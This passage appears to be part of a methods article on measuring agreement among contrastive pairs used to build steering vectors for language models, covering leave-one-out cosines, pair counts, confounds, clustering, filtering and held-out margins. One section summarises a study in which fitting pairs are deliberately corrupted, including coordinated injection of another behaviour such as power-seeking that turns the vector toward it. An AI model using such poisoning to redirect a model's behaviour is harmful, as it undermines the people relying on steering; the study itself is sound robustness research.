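For n = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the full-mean cosine is √0.28 = 0.53 and the leave-one-out cosine is 0.2/√0.289 = 0.37. As n grows, the full-mean cosine falls and the leave-one-out cosine rises, both approaching √ρ = 0.45.

| Pairs (n) | ρ = 0: full-mean | ρ = 0: leave-one-out | ρ = 0.05: full-mean | ρ = 0.05: leave-one-out | ρ = 0.2: full-mean | ρ = 0.2: leave-one-out |
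|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 250 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The full-mean cosine is higher for ten pairs with nothing in common (0.32) than for 250 pairs with some real agreement (0.23). The leave-one-out cosine doesn't have this problem, but it is a little low when n is small, because the mean of the other differences (only nine of them for ten pairs) is noisy. Only ρ has the same expected value at every n, so it is the best measure for comparing datasets of different sizes.

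The full-mean formula holds more generally than this derivation suggests. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, studied differences between word vectors, such as Paris minus France. They proved that if every difference has length 1, the average full-mean cosine is exactly √((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n), whether or not the pairwise cosines are equal. One can therefore recover ρ from a published average f:

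ρ = (n f² − 1) / (n − 1)

If the average is 0.35, ρ is about 0.12 with 250 pairs and about 0.08 with 20. With eight pairs, an average of 0.35 implies no agreement, because 1/√8 is about 0.35.

Real differences vary in length, and the cosines of longer ones are inflated more. Suppose ten differences are perpendicular, nine of them with length 1 and one with length 3. The long difference has a full-mean cosine of 0.71 and the others 0.24. Its length alone makes it look like the most typical pair. All ten leave-one-out cosines are zero.

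A long difference can still distort the leave-one-out cosines of the other pairs, because it dominates the mean they are compared with. Scaling every difference to length 1 before averaging prevents this. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, build the steering vector itself by adding up the scaled differences. They treat the directions as samples from a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped distribution on the surface of a sphere, for which this sum gives the maximum-likelihood estimate of the centre. With the usual unscaled v, one can compute the cosines with and without scaling, and a large gap between the results means that a few long differences dominate. The gap would probably be small in Braun's data, where the distribution of lengths had a single peak and was roughly symmetric in all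 36 datasets.

### Computing and reporting it

The calculation doesn't require n separate averages:

1. Add up all the pair differences once to get the sum S.
2. For each pair, subtract its own difference to get S − δ_i.
3. Compute the cosine between δ_i and S − δ_i.

Dividing S − δ_i by n − 1 is unnecessary because cosine doesn't depend on length. For 500 pairs whose differences have 4,096 numbers each, the calculation takes a few million multiplications per layer, so running it at every layer is practical. The average pairwise cosine, ρ, can also be computed without looping over all combinations. If U is the sum of the differences after scaling each to length 1, then ρ = (|U|² − n) / (n(n − 1)).

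The differences are easy to centre by mistake, because some software for principal component analysis subtracts the mean from the data by default. S is then zero, so S − δ_i equals −δ_i and every leave-one-out cosine is exactly −1, however well the pairs agree.

Leaving out a single pair is also not enough when the dataset contains paraphrases. If each question appears in five versions, four near-copies of δ_i remain in the mean, and the cosine is again too high. Step 2 should then subtract the differences of all five versions. Related differences can also inflate the average pairwise cosine. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this average to narrow down the layers worth trying. For each concept, it applies five pairs of opposing instructions to 100 questions, which gives 500 differences and 124,750 pairwise cosines at each layer. About a fifth of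 those cosines compare two differences from the same pair of instructions. If each pair of instructions adds something of its own to the activations, such as a trace of its wording, these comparisons raise the average. Recomputing the average using only differences that share neither a question nor a pair of instructions would show how much it was inflated.

The third mistake is to overlook the scale of the coordinates. A single coordinate with large values can produce a high cosine. For example, the differences (1, 3) and (−1, 3) have a cosine of 0.8 only because both are large on the second coordinate. If we measure that coordinate in units three times as large, they become (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and the cosine is 0. Park and colleagues ask what cosine similarity means in a model's representation space and propose a different way of multiplying vectors, which they call a causal inner product.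 A simple precaution with ordinary cosines is to drop the few coordinates that contribute most to S and recompute it. If the agreement disappears, it was confined to those coordinates.

An average is a poor summary of the results because it can hide pairs that point the wrong way. Forty pairs with a leave-one-out cosine of 0.4 have the same average as 36 pairs at 0.5 and four at −0.5. It is better to report the median, the lowest few values and the share below zero, together with n, the number of independent questions, the layer and the token position. For an invented dataset of 40 pairs, the report might give a median of 0.41, lowest values of −0.31, −0.08 and 0.02, and two of 40 pairs below zero.

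A pair's leave-one-out cosine is negative exactly when the mean difference of the other pairs would put its two members in the wrong order, so the share below zero is the share of pairs ordered wrongly. The median measures how large the shared part of each difference is, and a median of 0.2 can occur whether the direction orders nearly every pair correctly or often fails. In 100 effective dimensions, with noise spread evenly over them, a ρ of 0.05 limits the typical cosine to 0.22, yet about 99% of pairs would have a positive cosine. With ten effective dimensions and the same ρ, only about 77% would.

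The pairs with the lowest values are worth reading first. If most pairs are near 0.4 and one is at −0.31, someone may have swapped its two members by mistake, though a pair can disagree for other reasons. Correcting a label error is legitimate, but deleting pairs only because they score low raises the agreement among the rest even in pure noise, so the report should also include the figures from before the deletion.

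### How many pairs are enough

The average pairwise cosine predicts how closely a second set of pairs would reproduce the vector, under the same assumptions as before. Take two separate sets of n unit differences, in which any two differences have cosine ρ. The sums of the two sets have a dot product of n²ρ, and each sum has a squared length of n(1 + (n − 1)ρ). The expected cosine between the two mean vectors is therefore about

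r = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Psychologists know this expression as the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how the reliability of a test grows with the number of questions. Solving for n gives the number of pairs needed to reach a chosen r:

n = r(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − r))

| Average pairwise cosine (ρ) | Pairs for r = 0.90 | Pairs for r = 0.95 | Pairs for r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 19 | 99 |
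| 0.2 | 36 | 76 | 396 |
| 0.1 | 81 | 171 | 891 |
| 0.05 | 171 | 361 | 1,881 |
| 0.02 | 441 | 931 | 4,851 |

The number of pairs needed depends on the behaviour. Reaching a cosine of 0.95 takes 76 pairs when ρ is 0.2 and 361 when ρ is 0.05. If ρ is zero, no number of pairs is enough. One can compute ρ on a pilot set of a few dozen pairs and read the required number from the table, though an estimate from so few pairs is rough and needs an interval. Only independent fitting pairs count toward these numbers.

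Two estimated vectors differ from each other more than either differs from the direction that unlimited pairs would give. The expected cosine with that limiting direction is √r, so when two separate vectors have a cosine of 0.95, each has a cosine of about 0.97 with the limiting direction. Noise also limits the cosine between vectors for different behaviours or prompts. If r is 0.6 for both vectors, their cosine will be about 0.6 even if the underlying directions are identical. Braun and colleagues had this problem when they compared styles of prompt. With 5 to 30 samples, vectors from the same style varied so much that the variation hid the differences between styles. This is consistent with the formula, which at ρ = 0.05 gives an expected cosine of 0.21 for two vectors from five pairs each and 0.61 for two from 30 pairs each.

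The shortfall from 1 is (1 − ρ)/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is roughly proportional to 1/n when nρ is large. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 takes about twice as many pairs, and going from 0.95 to 0.99 takes about five times as many.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found the same rate for a related direction. A concept activation vector usually comes from a classifier that separates examples of a concept, such as pictures of stripes, from N random examples. They measured the vector's variability by summing the variances of its coordinates, and proved that this sum falls as 1/N for several fitting methods. For a difference of means, the sum equals the total variance of the random examples divided by N. They confirmed the rate with image, table, text and multimodal models, using between 10 and 300 random examples and computing 50 vectors at each size.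 When they compared methods on tabular data, the difference of means was the most stable for a given amount of computing time.

For the mean difference, the 1/N rule is the ordinary rule for the variance of an average. The theorem is more informative about trained classifiers, for which the rate was less obvious. But Wenkmann and Garreau kept the concept examples fixed and varied only the random ones. As N grows, the vector converges to a limit that depends on those concept examples, and adding random examples can't correct for an unrepresentative set. The equivalent mistake with steering vectors would be to hold the positive prompts fixed, resample only the negative ones and report the result as the stability of the whole vector.

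They also studied the share of inputs for which a small step along a concept activation vector would raise the score of a given class, which is often used to summarise these vectors. In most of their experiments, the variance of this share stopped falling even as the vectors became more stable. They attribute this to inputs close to the boundary, which switch sides after even a slight change in the vector. The share of leave-one-out cosines below zero also depends only on signs, so it can fluctuate for the same reason if many cosines are close to zero.

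Whether a given r is high enough depends on how the vector will be used, because steering with a noisy vector adds noise to the model along with the signal. At ρ = 0.05, a vector from ten pairs has a cosine of only 0.59 with the limiting direction, and its perpendicular component is 0.81 of its length. With 250 pairs, these figures are 0.96 and 0.27. This noise may explain a pattern in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, which varied both the number of examples and the steering strength for a "vegan" persona. Vectors from small datasets worked best at low strengths, while vectors from larger datasets kept improving as the strength rose, and text quality collapsed only at higher strengths. Steering strongly with a vector from few examples would add mostly noise. However, the experiment did not measure agreement across pairs, so this explanation is a conjecture.

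### Braun's convergence experiment

Braun tested how many pairs a steering vector needs, using 36 datasets and activations from layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat. For each dataset, he computed a reference vector from 500 pairs. He then drew 25 random subsets at each size from 15 to 150 pairs, in steps of 15, and computed the cosine between each subset's vector and the reference. For most datasets, the average cosine was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. He concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for most datasets, and used 250 in his other experiments.

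These cosines are higher than a comparison between separate sets would give, because each subset was part of the reference. If the differences were perpendicular and had nothing in common, the cosine between the mean of m of them and the mean of all n would still be √(m/n). For 150 pairs out of 500 that is 0.55. With an average pairwise cosine of ρ, the expected value is

√( m(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / (n(1 + (m − 1)ρ)) )

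Solving this for ρ lets us predict how well two vectors from separate sets would agree. The last two columns below come from this calculation, not from the thesis, and assume that the differences have unit length and equal pairwise cosines.

| Pairs in subset | Cosine with the 500-pair reference, most datasets | Cosine for noise alone | Lowest ρ consistent with the result | Cosine between two separate sets of this size |
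|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | above 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| 150 | above 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.86 |

A dataset that only just reached 0.95 at 150 pairs would give a cosine of about 0.86 between the vectors from two separate sets of 150 pairs. Braun's recommendation is still fairly sound. In that dataset, the vector from 150 pairs would have a cosine of 0.93 with the limiting direction, rising to 0.95 with his default of 250 pairs. Most datasets did better than this, and those with higher agreement converged faster, as the formula predicts. The results come from one layer of one model, using multiple-choice questions with the answer already filled in. Less uniform prompts could easily need more pairs.

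Overlap also affects the cosines above 0.99 that Braun and colleagues found with repeated samples of 200 to 500. Each of their datasets has 1,000 items, so two random samples of 500 share at least 250 items on average. That overlap alone would give a cosine of about 0.5 if the differences were pure noise. For two sets of 200 pairs with no pairs in common to reach 0.99, ρ would have to be about 0.33, which is well above the minimum that the convergence curves imply.

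Splitting the pairs into two halves with no question in common avoids the problem. The cosine between the two halves' vectors then estimates r for half the number of pairs, and 2r/(1 + r) converts it to an estimate for the full number. If the vectors from two halves of 250 pairs have a cosine of 0.90, the vectors from two separate sets of 500 should have a cosine of about 0.95. Averaging over several random splits makes the estimate depend less on any one split.

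### Agreement for the wrong reason

The pairs may agree because the positive answer always has the same letter, rather than because of the behaviour. Suppose the letter adds the same vector of length 1 to every pair difference, and the rest of each difference has length 2 and is orthogonal to everything else. Every pairwise cosine is then 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The leave-one-out cosines approach 0.45 as the dataset grows, with none far below it, and the mean differences of two separate sets of 76 pairs have a cosine of 0.95. The direction looks sound by every measure in this section, although it represents only the letter. A consistent difference in length between positive and negative prompts, or a template that only the positive prompts use, has the same effect.

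Balancing the answer letter across pairs removes it from v but also lowers the agreement. Suppose the behaviour accounts for 10% of the squared length of each difference, the letter for 20%, and details of the question for the rest. If the positive answer is always "B", ρ is 0.3. If it is "B" in half the pairs and "A" in the rest, two pairs with the same letter have a cosine of 0.3, two pairs with different letters have a cosine of −0.1, and the average is about 0.1. Anyone who chooses between datasets by their agreement will therefore tend to prefer the confounded one, even though the balanced one gives a better vector.

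Half the sum of the two averages, 0.1, is the share that comes from the behaviour, and half their difference, 0.2, is the share that comes from the letter. The same calculation works for any feature you can balance across the pairs, such as which member is longer.

Fournier and colleagues developed baselines for the corresponding problem in word vectors. The difference between Paris and France may be parallel to the difference between Beijing and China because the vectors encode which capital belongs to which country. But it may also be parallel simply because all capitals lie in one region of the space and all countries in another. In that case, Beijing minus France would be about as parallel to the others as Paris minus France. They computed ρ for 40 relations with up to 50 word pairs each, then again after shuffling the second words within a relation, and again after joining the first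 words of one relation to the second words of another. These are their averages for word2vec, a widely used set of word vectors:

| Type of relation | Real pairs | Re-paired within the relation | First and second words from different relations of the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional (singular and plural) | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.147 |
| Derivational (word formation) | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.120 |
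| Encyclopedic (country and capital) | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.260 |
| Lexicographic (synonyms, antonyms) | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.093 |

Encyclopedic relations kept most of their agreement after re-pairing, and mismatched relations agreed even better than the real encyclopedic ones. Inflectional relations kept little more than a third, so the correct pairing matters for them. Fournier and colleagues also found that a cosine between two real differences exceeded one between two re-paired differences 85% of the time for inflectional relations and 56% for encyclopedic ones, where chance is 50%. Completely random words gave 0.000, and against a baseline of zero every value in the table, except perhaps the smallest, would look like real agreement.

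For steering vectors, re-pairing means subtracting the negative activation of one question from the positive activation of another. The cosines should fall, because the content of two different questions doesn't cancel. If they hardly fall, matching by question removed little, and the agreement comes from a general offset between positive and negative activations. A steering vector is such an offset, so this isn't a defect in itself. But the offset may come from the behaviour or from the format, and re-pairing can't distinguish between them. For example, if the positive answers all use one letter and the negative answers another, that difference remains however the questions are paired.

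Pairs for an unrelated concept in the same format can show whether the myopia pairs agree because of a shared letter, length or template. The mean difference u for that concept should come from n − 1 pairs, as v_{−i} does, because a cosine with a mean depends on how many pairs were averaged. If the myopia differences have a median cosine of 0.45 with the mean of the other myopia pairs and 0.40 with u, most of their agreement has little to do with myopia. If the medians are 0.45 and 0.05, the shared format explains little of the agreement. To test one feature, one can make pairs that differ only in that feature, for example in the answer letter on questions where neither answer is myopic, and compare v with their mean difference.

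*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) applies this comparison to a speech model. It computes a direction for each emotion from recordings of half of the ten speakers, then compares it with the directions from the other half. The angry direction had a cosine of 0.65 with its counterpart from the other half, only slightly higher than its cosine of 0.60 with the direction for surprise. The corresponding figures for happiness were 0.60 and 0.59. Only sadness stood out clearly, with a cosine to its counterpart 0.58 higher than to the nearest other emotion.

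Using separate speakers also mattered, because when the directions for two emotions came from the same ten voices, about a third of their apparent similarity was due to the speakers. An unrelated concept should therefore come from different questions, or the shared questions will raise the baseline. It should also be truly unrelated. Anger and surprise are both high-arousal emotions, so their directions may be close because the model represents arousal, and a cosine of 0.60 between them doesn't prove that either direction is an artefact of the recordings.

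## Why pairs disagree

Leave-one-out cosines can be equally low for two different reasons, and adding pairs helps with only one of them. If the differences share a direction that noise obscures, adding pairs improves the vector. But if half the differences point one way and half another, adding pairs only gives a more precise average of the two directions, which may suit neither half.

Researchers disagree about how to read low agreement. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when no single direction approximates the way a model represents the behaviour. Robertson and colleagues argue that a useful direction often exists but takes a long search to find. The matrix of cosines can help researchers decide which explanation fits a given behaviour, which they can't do from the average cosine alone.

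### Four patterns in the matrix of cosines

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix is cos(δ_i, δ_j). In the table, four invented datasets each have an average pairwise cosine of about 0.2, for different reasons.

| Cause | Entries of the matrix | How to see it | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | All near 0.2 | No ordering of the rows shows any structure | More pairs |
| Members swapped in 10% of pairs | 0.31 between two correct pairs, −0.31 between a correct and a swapped one | A few rows are mostly negative | Correcting the labels |
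| Two clusters of equal size | 0.4 within a cluster, 0 between clusters | Blocks appear after sorting the rows by similarity | Possibly one vector per cluster |
| Direction turns with the question | 0.7 for the same question, 0.2 for different questions | Small blocks appear after sorting by question | Possibly a vector that depends on the input |

With 100 effective dimensions, single entries scatter by about 0.1 around these values, so averages over a row or a block are more reliable.

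A swapped pair has negative cosines with the correct pairs and positive ones with other swapped pairs. A small cluster of correctly ordered pairs whose differences point the other way produces the same pattern, so someone has to read the pairs to tell which it is. A pair unrelated to the behaviour, perhaps because its text was cut off, has cosines near zero with the other pairs. A pair with an unusually long difference doesn't stand out, because cosines ignore length. For one concept in Gemma 3 27B, an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge, Robertson and colleagues found a few differences roughly ten times as long as the rest. Scaling every difference to length 1 before averaging raised the steering score by 6.5 points out of 100.

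Features other than the behaviour can also produce blocks. The balanced myopia pairs in the previous section would form two blocks purely because of the answer letter, but this does no harm because the letter cancels in the mean. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lists topic, writing style and length as other features that a mean difference can pick up, and warns that imbalances may remain even after researchers balance the dataset for these features. It is therefore worth checking what the pairs in a block have in common before treating them as a separate version of the behaviour.

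### Crossing framings with questions

If each question appears in only one pair, a direction that changes with the question can't be distinguished from noise. Each pair's difference deviates from the shared direction, but the data can't show whether a second pair on the same question would deviate similarly. Crossing P framings with Q questions makes this testable. A framing is a pair of opposing instructions, such as "be humorous" and "be serious", and the model answers every question under both instructions of every framing.

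The data from Robertson and colleagues described in the previous section have this design, with P = 5 and Q = 100 for each of 20 concepts. At each layer, 1,000 of the cosines compare two differences that share a question but not a framing. Write γ for the average of those 1,000 and A for the average of all the cosines, which is the ρ of the previous section. The paper defines concept granularity as

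G = γ / A

and averages it over layers, using activations at the last token of the prompt. If γ is 0.6 and A is 0.5, G is 1.2, so differences agree somewhat better within a question than overall. G is also 1.2 if γ is 0.12 and A is 0.10. Independent noise lowers both averages by the same factor and leaves the ratio alone, which is what makes granularity a measure of rotation. For the same reason, it has to be reported together with A, because it contains no information about how high the agreement is.

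A granularity near 1 is supposed to mean that the direction is stable across questions. However, half of the 20 concepts have values below 1 in Gemma 3 27B, down to 0.73 for "hallucinating". A simple model, not taken from the paper, shows how this can happen. Suppose that a share s of each difference's squared length is common to all differences, a share q is specific to the question and a share p is specific to the framing. Two differences then have a cosine of s + q if they share a question, s + p if they share a framing, and s if they share neither. About a fifth of all comparisons share a framing, so the overall average, A, is roughly s + 0.2p. With s = 0.2, q = 0 and p = 0.38, granularity is 0.73. A value well below 1 can therefore mean that the differences vary with the framing, and reporting the average cosine separately for each of the three cases would show this.

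For concepts with higher granularity, the search for a layer and strength took more trials to reach 95% of its best score (r = 0.44), and the best score was lower (r = −0.46). The score is the mean of a language model's ratings of how strongly the text expresses the concept and how coherent it is. The abstract reports both figures as Pearson correlations, but the body reports −0.46 as a Spearman rank correlation and gives 0.37 as the rank correlation between granularity and the number of trials. Either way, granularity accounts for at most about a fifth of the variation.

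The pooled data cover 20 concepts, each tested in three models, so the 60 observations are not independent. Differences between the models don't explain the result, because the rank correlation with the best score, calculated from the paper's values for each concept, is negative within each model (−0.38, −0.45 and −0.51). It is less clear whether rotation itself makes steering difficult. Robertson and colleagues observe that the high-granularity concepts tend to be very specific, such as constantly mentioning numbers, and specific concepts might be hard to steer for other reasons.

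They also split the scatter of the differences around their mean with a two-way analysis of variance, this time on activations averaged over the response. The question accounted for 42% of the scatter, the framing for 16%, and their interaction for 42%. They read the question's 42% as genuine variation in how the concept appears, which no single vector could represent. That figure is too high because each question's average comes from only five noisy differences, so it varies by chance. In pure noise, the question's share would be 99/499, or 20%. The standard correction gives about 30% for the question, 19% for the framing, and 51% for everything else. Since each combination of framing and question produced only one difference, that remainder mixes real interaction with noise. Sampling several responses per combination would separate them.

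### Corrupted and mislabelled pairs

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, damaged up to 40% of the fitting pairs on purpose. They worked with six multiple-choice behaviours, including myopia and power-seeking, and three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. Each vector came from 800 pairs. They measured its effect on 200 test questions by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the answer showing the behaviour minus its score for the other answer. There were three kinds of damage:

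- **Random corruption** replaces pairs with activations from strings of random characters.
- **Mislabelling** swaps the positive and negative members.
- **Coordinated corruption** replaces pairs with pairs for another of the six behaviours.

Steering still mostly worked when 10 to 20% of the pairs were corrupted. At higher levels of corruption, random text still did little harm, while mislabelling weakened steering considerably for most behaviours. Coordinated corruption had the strongest effect and could also make the vector steer toward the injected behaviour.

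Most of this follows from how each kind of corruption changes the mean difference. Let μ be the clean mean difference and u the mean difference for the injected behaviour, both of length 1. Corrupting 30% of the pairs with random text leaves 0.7μ, because random text adds nothing on average. Mislabelling 30% gives 0.7μ − 0.3μ = 0.4μ, and coordinated corruption of 30% gives 0.7μ + 0.3u. The last two rows use cosines between μ and u that Anderson and colleagues measured.

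| 30% of pairs corrupted | Length along μ | Cosine with μ |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Members swapped | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Another behaviour, cosine −0.67 with the target | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Another behaviour, cosine 0.80 with the target | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The measured geometry has the same pattern. Random text and mislabelling shortened the vector, mislabelling much more, but hardly changed its direction. Only coordinated corruption turned it noticeably. Anderson and colleagues had tuned the steering strength on the clean vector and kept it fixed, so a shorter vector steered less. They point out that retuning the strength would undo nearly all the damage from mislabelling.

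This reassurance depends on having 800 pairs, because swapped pairs weaken the signal without reducing the noise. With an average pairwise cosine of 0.2 before corruption, swapping 30% of the labels lowers the expected cosine with the clean direction from nearly 1 to 0.98 for 800 pairs. For 50 pairs, it falls from 0.96 to 0.79, so retuning alone may not be enough for a small dataset.

A robust mean is an average designed to limit the influence of bad data. Anderson and colleagues recommend an estimator by Lee and Valiant, which uses the ordinary mean to locate the central part of the data and gives points outside it less weight the further away they are. They apply it to the positive and negative activations separately and subtract the results. With random corruption, the resulting vector steered as well as one built from the clean pairs alone until 30% of the pairs were corrupted. With mislabelling,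 the estimator recovered most of the length the vector had lost and came close to the clean result, except when 40% of the pairs were mislabelled. On clean data it made almost no difference.

The estimator also removed most of the effect of coordinated corruption when the injected behaviour pointed roughly the opposite way, but it became unreliable when the two behaviours were similar. Activations for power-seeking are close to those for wealth-seeking, so distance from the centre doesn't show which ones were injected. In one such case the estimator gave less weight to genuine pairs, and its result was closer to the injected direction than the ordinary mean was. The matrix of cosines has the same limitation. If pairs within each behaviour have a cosine of 0.2 and the two behaviours' directions have a cosine of −0.67, cosines between pairs from different behaviours would be about −0.13, which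 is easy to see. If the directions have a cosine of 0.80, those cosines would be about 0.16, which is hard to distinguish from 0.2.

Three other robust estimators did worse, and most of their results were almost identical to the ordinary mean. One of them often found no outliers. These methods assume that activations are normally distributed, which they aren't, and there were more dimensions than pairs. A second experiment with 8,068 pairs gave similar results, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. Taking the robust mean of the pair differences usually removed less of the corruption than taking a robust mean of each class separately.

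### Several directions instead of one

When the matrix shows clusters, one option is to keep only the largest. Robertson and colleagues average the differences for each framing over all questions, compare the five averages, and keep the largest group whose members all have cosines above 0.7 with each other. For "hallucinating" in Gemma 2 2B, this excluded the same two framings at nearly every layer where it excluded any, and improved the best steering score by 3.2 points. In Gemma 3 27B, two other framings stood out, and excluding them lowered the score by 1.3 points in matched comparisons. Because the matrix didn't predict whether excluding framings would help, they added a pilot test of ten matched steering runs. Clustering passed the pilot in only 6 of 60 cases, and apart from the 3.2-point improvement, the gains were between 0 and 1.6 points.

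Another option is to keep all the clusters and give each its own direction. In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) steer attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. At each head they steer, they group the positive and negative activations separately into two to six clusters, then match each negative cluster with a positive one so that the resulting directions agree as closely as possible. As the model generates text, the method picks the direction that best suits the current activation. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this improved the combined rate of truthful and informative answers by 9.9% on average over the best fixed-direction method.

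The gain on new questions is better evidence than the clusters, because a clustering algorithm set to find four clusters will find them even in noise. Wang and colleagues fitted the clusters on half of the questions and kept the other half for the final evaluation. But they clustered activations rather than pair differences, and activations can group by topic even when every pair difference points the same way. The result supports steering different inputs differently, but it doesn't show that the pair differences form clusters.

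In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) allow each difference to be a mixture of directions. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild each difference as a weighted sum of about four of the 16 directions it learns. It separated a mean difference between biomedical and general text into directions for cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. In seven of eight settings, steering with one of these directions had, on average, a more consistent effect across instructions than steering with the mean difference.

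The decomposition isn't unique. The directions change somewhat with the random seed, and a larger autoencoder finds finer ones. Singular value decomposition, a standard method that needs no training, gave directions with similar consistency scores but different meanings. The autoencoder also needs far more data than computing a mean does. Hiramatsu and colleagues sampled 8,192 prompts with responses from each dataset. With only a few hundred pairs, it is more realistic to sort the matrix and read the pairs.

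### Dropping pairs that disagree

Filtering raises agreement whether or not it improves anything. Hiramatsu and colleagues use language models to filter directions from an autoencoder. To check how much of their result came from the filter, they applied it to 16 randomly picked differences instead. Some survived in seven of the eight settings, and in five of those seven the survivors were more consistent than the mean difference. The filter partly tested whether a candidate steered consistently, so some consistency among the survivors was guaranteed. The autoencoder still beat the random differences in six of the seven settings, and 36 of its directions survived, compared with 13 random differences.

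The same selection can spoil a held-out test. Suppose 400 pair differences are pure noise, with 100 effective dimensions. By the formula in the section on overfitting, about 69% of them have a positive margin on their own mean. Dropping the others leaves 277 pairs, which we split into 200 for fitting and 77 for testing. Under the same assumptions, the refitted vector orders about 80% of the test pairs correctly, although it would order only half of any new pairs correctly. The second fit doesn't use the test pairs, but they had already helped determine which pairs were kept.

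Filtering can also remove the pairs that expose a confound. Suppose, as in the previous section, that the behaviour makes up 10% of each difference's squared length and the answer letter 20%, and that the positive answer is "B" in 80% of the pairs. A typical "B" pair then has a positive dot product with the mean of the others (0.10 + 0.12), and a typical "A" pair has a slightly negative one (0.10 − 0.12). Dropping the negative pairs removes most of the "A" pairs, which partly cancel the letter's contribution to the mean.

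The safe order is to set the test pairs aside before computing any cosines. The researcher then chooses a filtering rule, such as dropping pairs with a leave-one-out cosine below −0.2, and applies it only to the fitting set. If there are several candidate rules, the researcher uses the selection set to choose between them. Finally, they score the vectors from the filtered and unfiltered fitting sets on the same test pairs. A mislabelled test pair may be corrected, as long as whoever checks the labels doesn't know how the pairs scored.

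A third vector, computed after dropping the same number of fitting pairs at random, shows whether the choice of pairs mattered. Filtering may well do no better than this random removal. When Robertson and colleagues dropped the least consistent framing for eight concepts, the steering score fell by 0.7 points on average, and they concluded that the excluded framing had more often contributed signal than noise. *What Can We Actually Steer?* likewise recommends collecting more pairs over searching for the most distinct ones.

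## Signed margins and held-out pair accuracy instead of peak activation

The signed margin of a pair is its positive member's projection on the steering vector minus its negative member's. It is far more informative on test pairs than on the pairs used to fit the vector. Held-out pair accuracy is the share of test pairs with a margin above zero. Researchers often look instead at peak activation, the largest projection on the vector over all the tokens of a text, but this can be high for reasons unrelated to the behaviour, such as the length of the text or one unusual word.

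### The margin and what it adds to accuracy

Let v be the mean difference of the fitting set. The signed margin of test pair j is

m_j = v · (a_j⁺ − a_j⁻) / |v|

The formula for held-out pairs is the same as for fitting pairs, but v no longer includes the pair's own difference. The table shows results for the vector v = (2, 1) from the first section on three new invented pairs.

| Test pair | δ | Signed margin | Cosine of δ with v |
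|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (1, 2) | 1.79 | 0.80 |
| 5 | (1, −3) | −0.45 | −0.14 |
| 6 | (3, 0) | 2.68 | 0.89 |

Two of the three margins are positive, so the pair accuracy is 67%. Accuracy counts a slight reversal the same as a large one. Suppose one vector has margins of 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.8 and −0.3 on five pairs, and another has the same first four and −5.3 on the fifth. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but the mean margin is 1.0 for the first and 0 for the second. The mean alone can also mislead, because four margins of −0.1 and one of 5.4 average 1.0 too, with an accuracy of 20%. A report should give both figures, with intervals, and list the most negative margins.

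The mean margin has a useful decomposition. If d is the mean difference of the test pairs, then

mean margin = |d| cos(v, d)

In the example, d is (1.67, −0.33). Its length is 1.70 and its cosine with v is 0.79. The product of the two is 1.34, the average of the three margins. A mean margin of 1.2 could come from a length of 4 and a cosine of 0.3, or from a length of 1.5 and a cosine of 0.8. In the first case the test pairs differ strongly, but mostly in some other direction. In the second they differ less, but v generalizes well to them.

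The mean margin is |v| on the fitting pairs but can be far smaller on test pairs. In the noise model from the section on overfitting, with 50 fitting pairs, 4,096 dimensions and a shared vector of length 2σ, the mean margin is 9.3σ on the fitting pairs and 0.43σ on test pairs.

When the test set is small, the length of d and its cosine with v are less reliable than their product, the mean margin. Noise makes d longer and turns it away from v, but these errors cancel on average in the product. With 50 test pairs in the same model, d is about 9.3σ long and has a cosine of 0.047 with v. With unlimited test pairs, the length would be 2σ and the cosine 0.216, and the product would still be 0.43σ. One can therefore compare mean margins, but not cosines, between test sets of different sizes.

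### Putting margins on a common scale

A margin is in the units of the activations, whose scale differs greatly between models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) measured the within-class variance of activations, averaged over coordinates, at one layer of each of three models. It was about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B. A typical coordinate therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.1 in Llama and 60 to 85 in Gemma, so a margin of 5 would be huge in Llama and negligible in Gemma. Margins from different layers of one model have the same problem to a lesser degree.

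Dividing a margin by the length of its pair difference gives cos(δ_j, v), the last column of the table above. The cosine has the same sign as the margin, so accuracy doesn't change, and a few long differences can't dominate the average. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) uses the average of these cosines as one measure of separation. It computes them on the pairs that produced the vector, so the average is the full-mean cosine discussed earlier and is too high when there are few pairs. Computing the average on test pairs avoids that bias.

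The ratio z of the mean margin to the standard deviation of the margins measures how consistent the margins are. If the margins are roughly normal, the pair accuracy should be close to Φ(z), which is 69% for z = 0.5, 84% for z = 1 and 98% for z = 2. An accuracy far from this prediction means the margins are not close to normal, perhaps because a few are extreme or because there are two groups of pairs.

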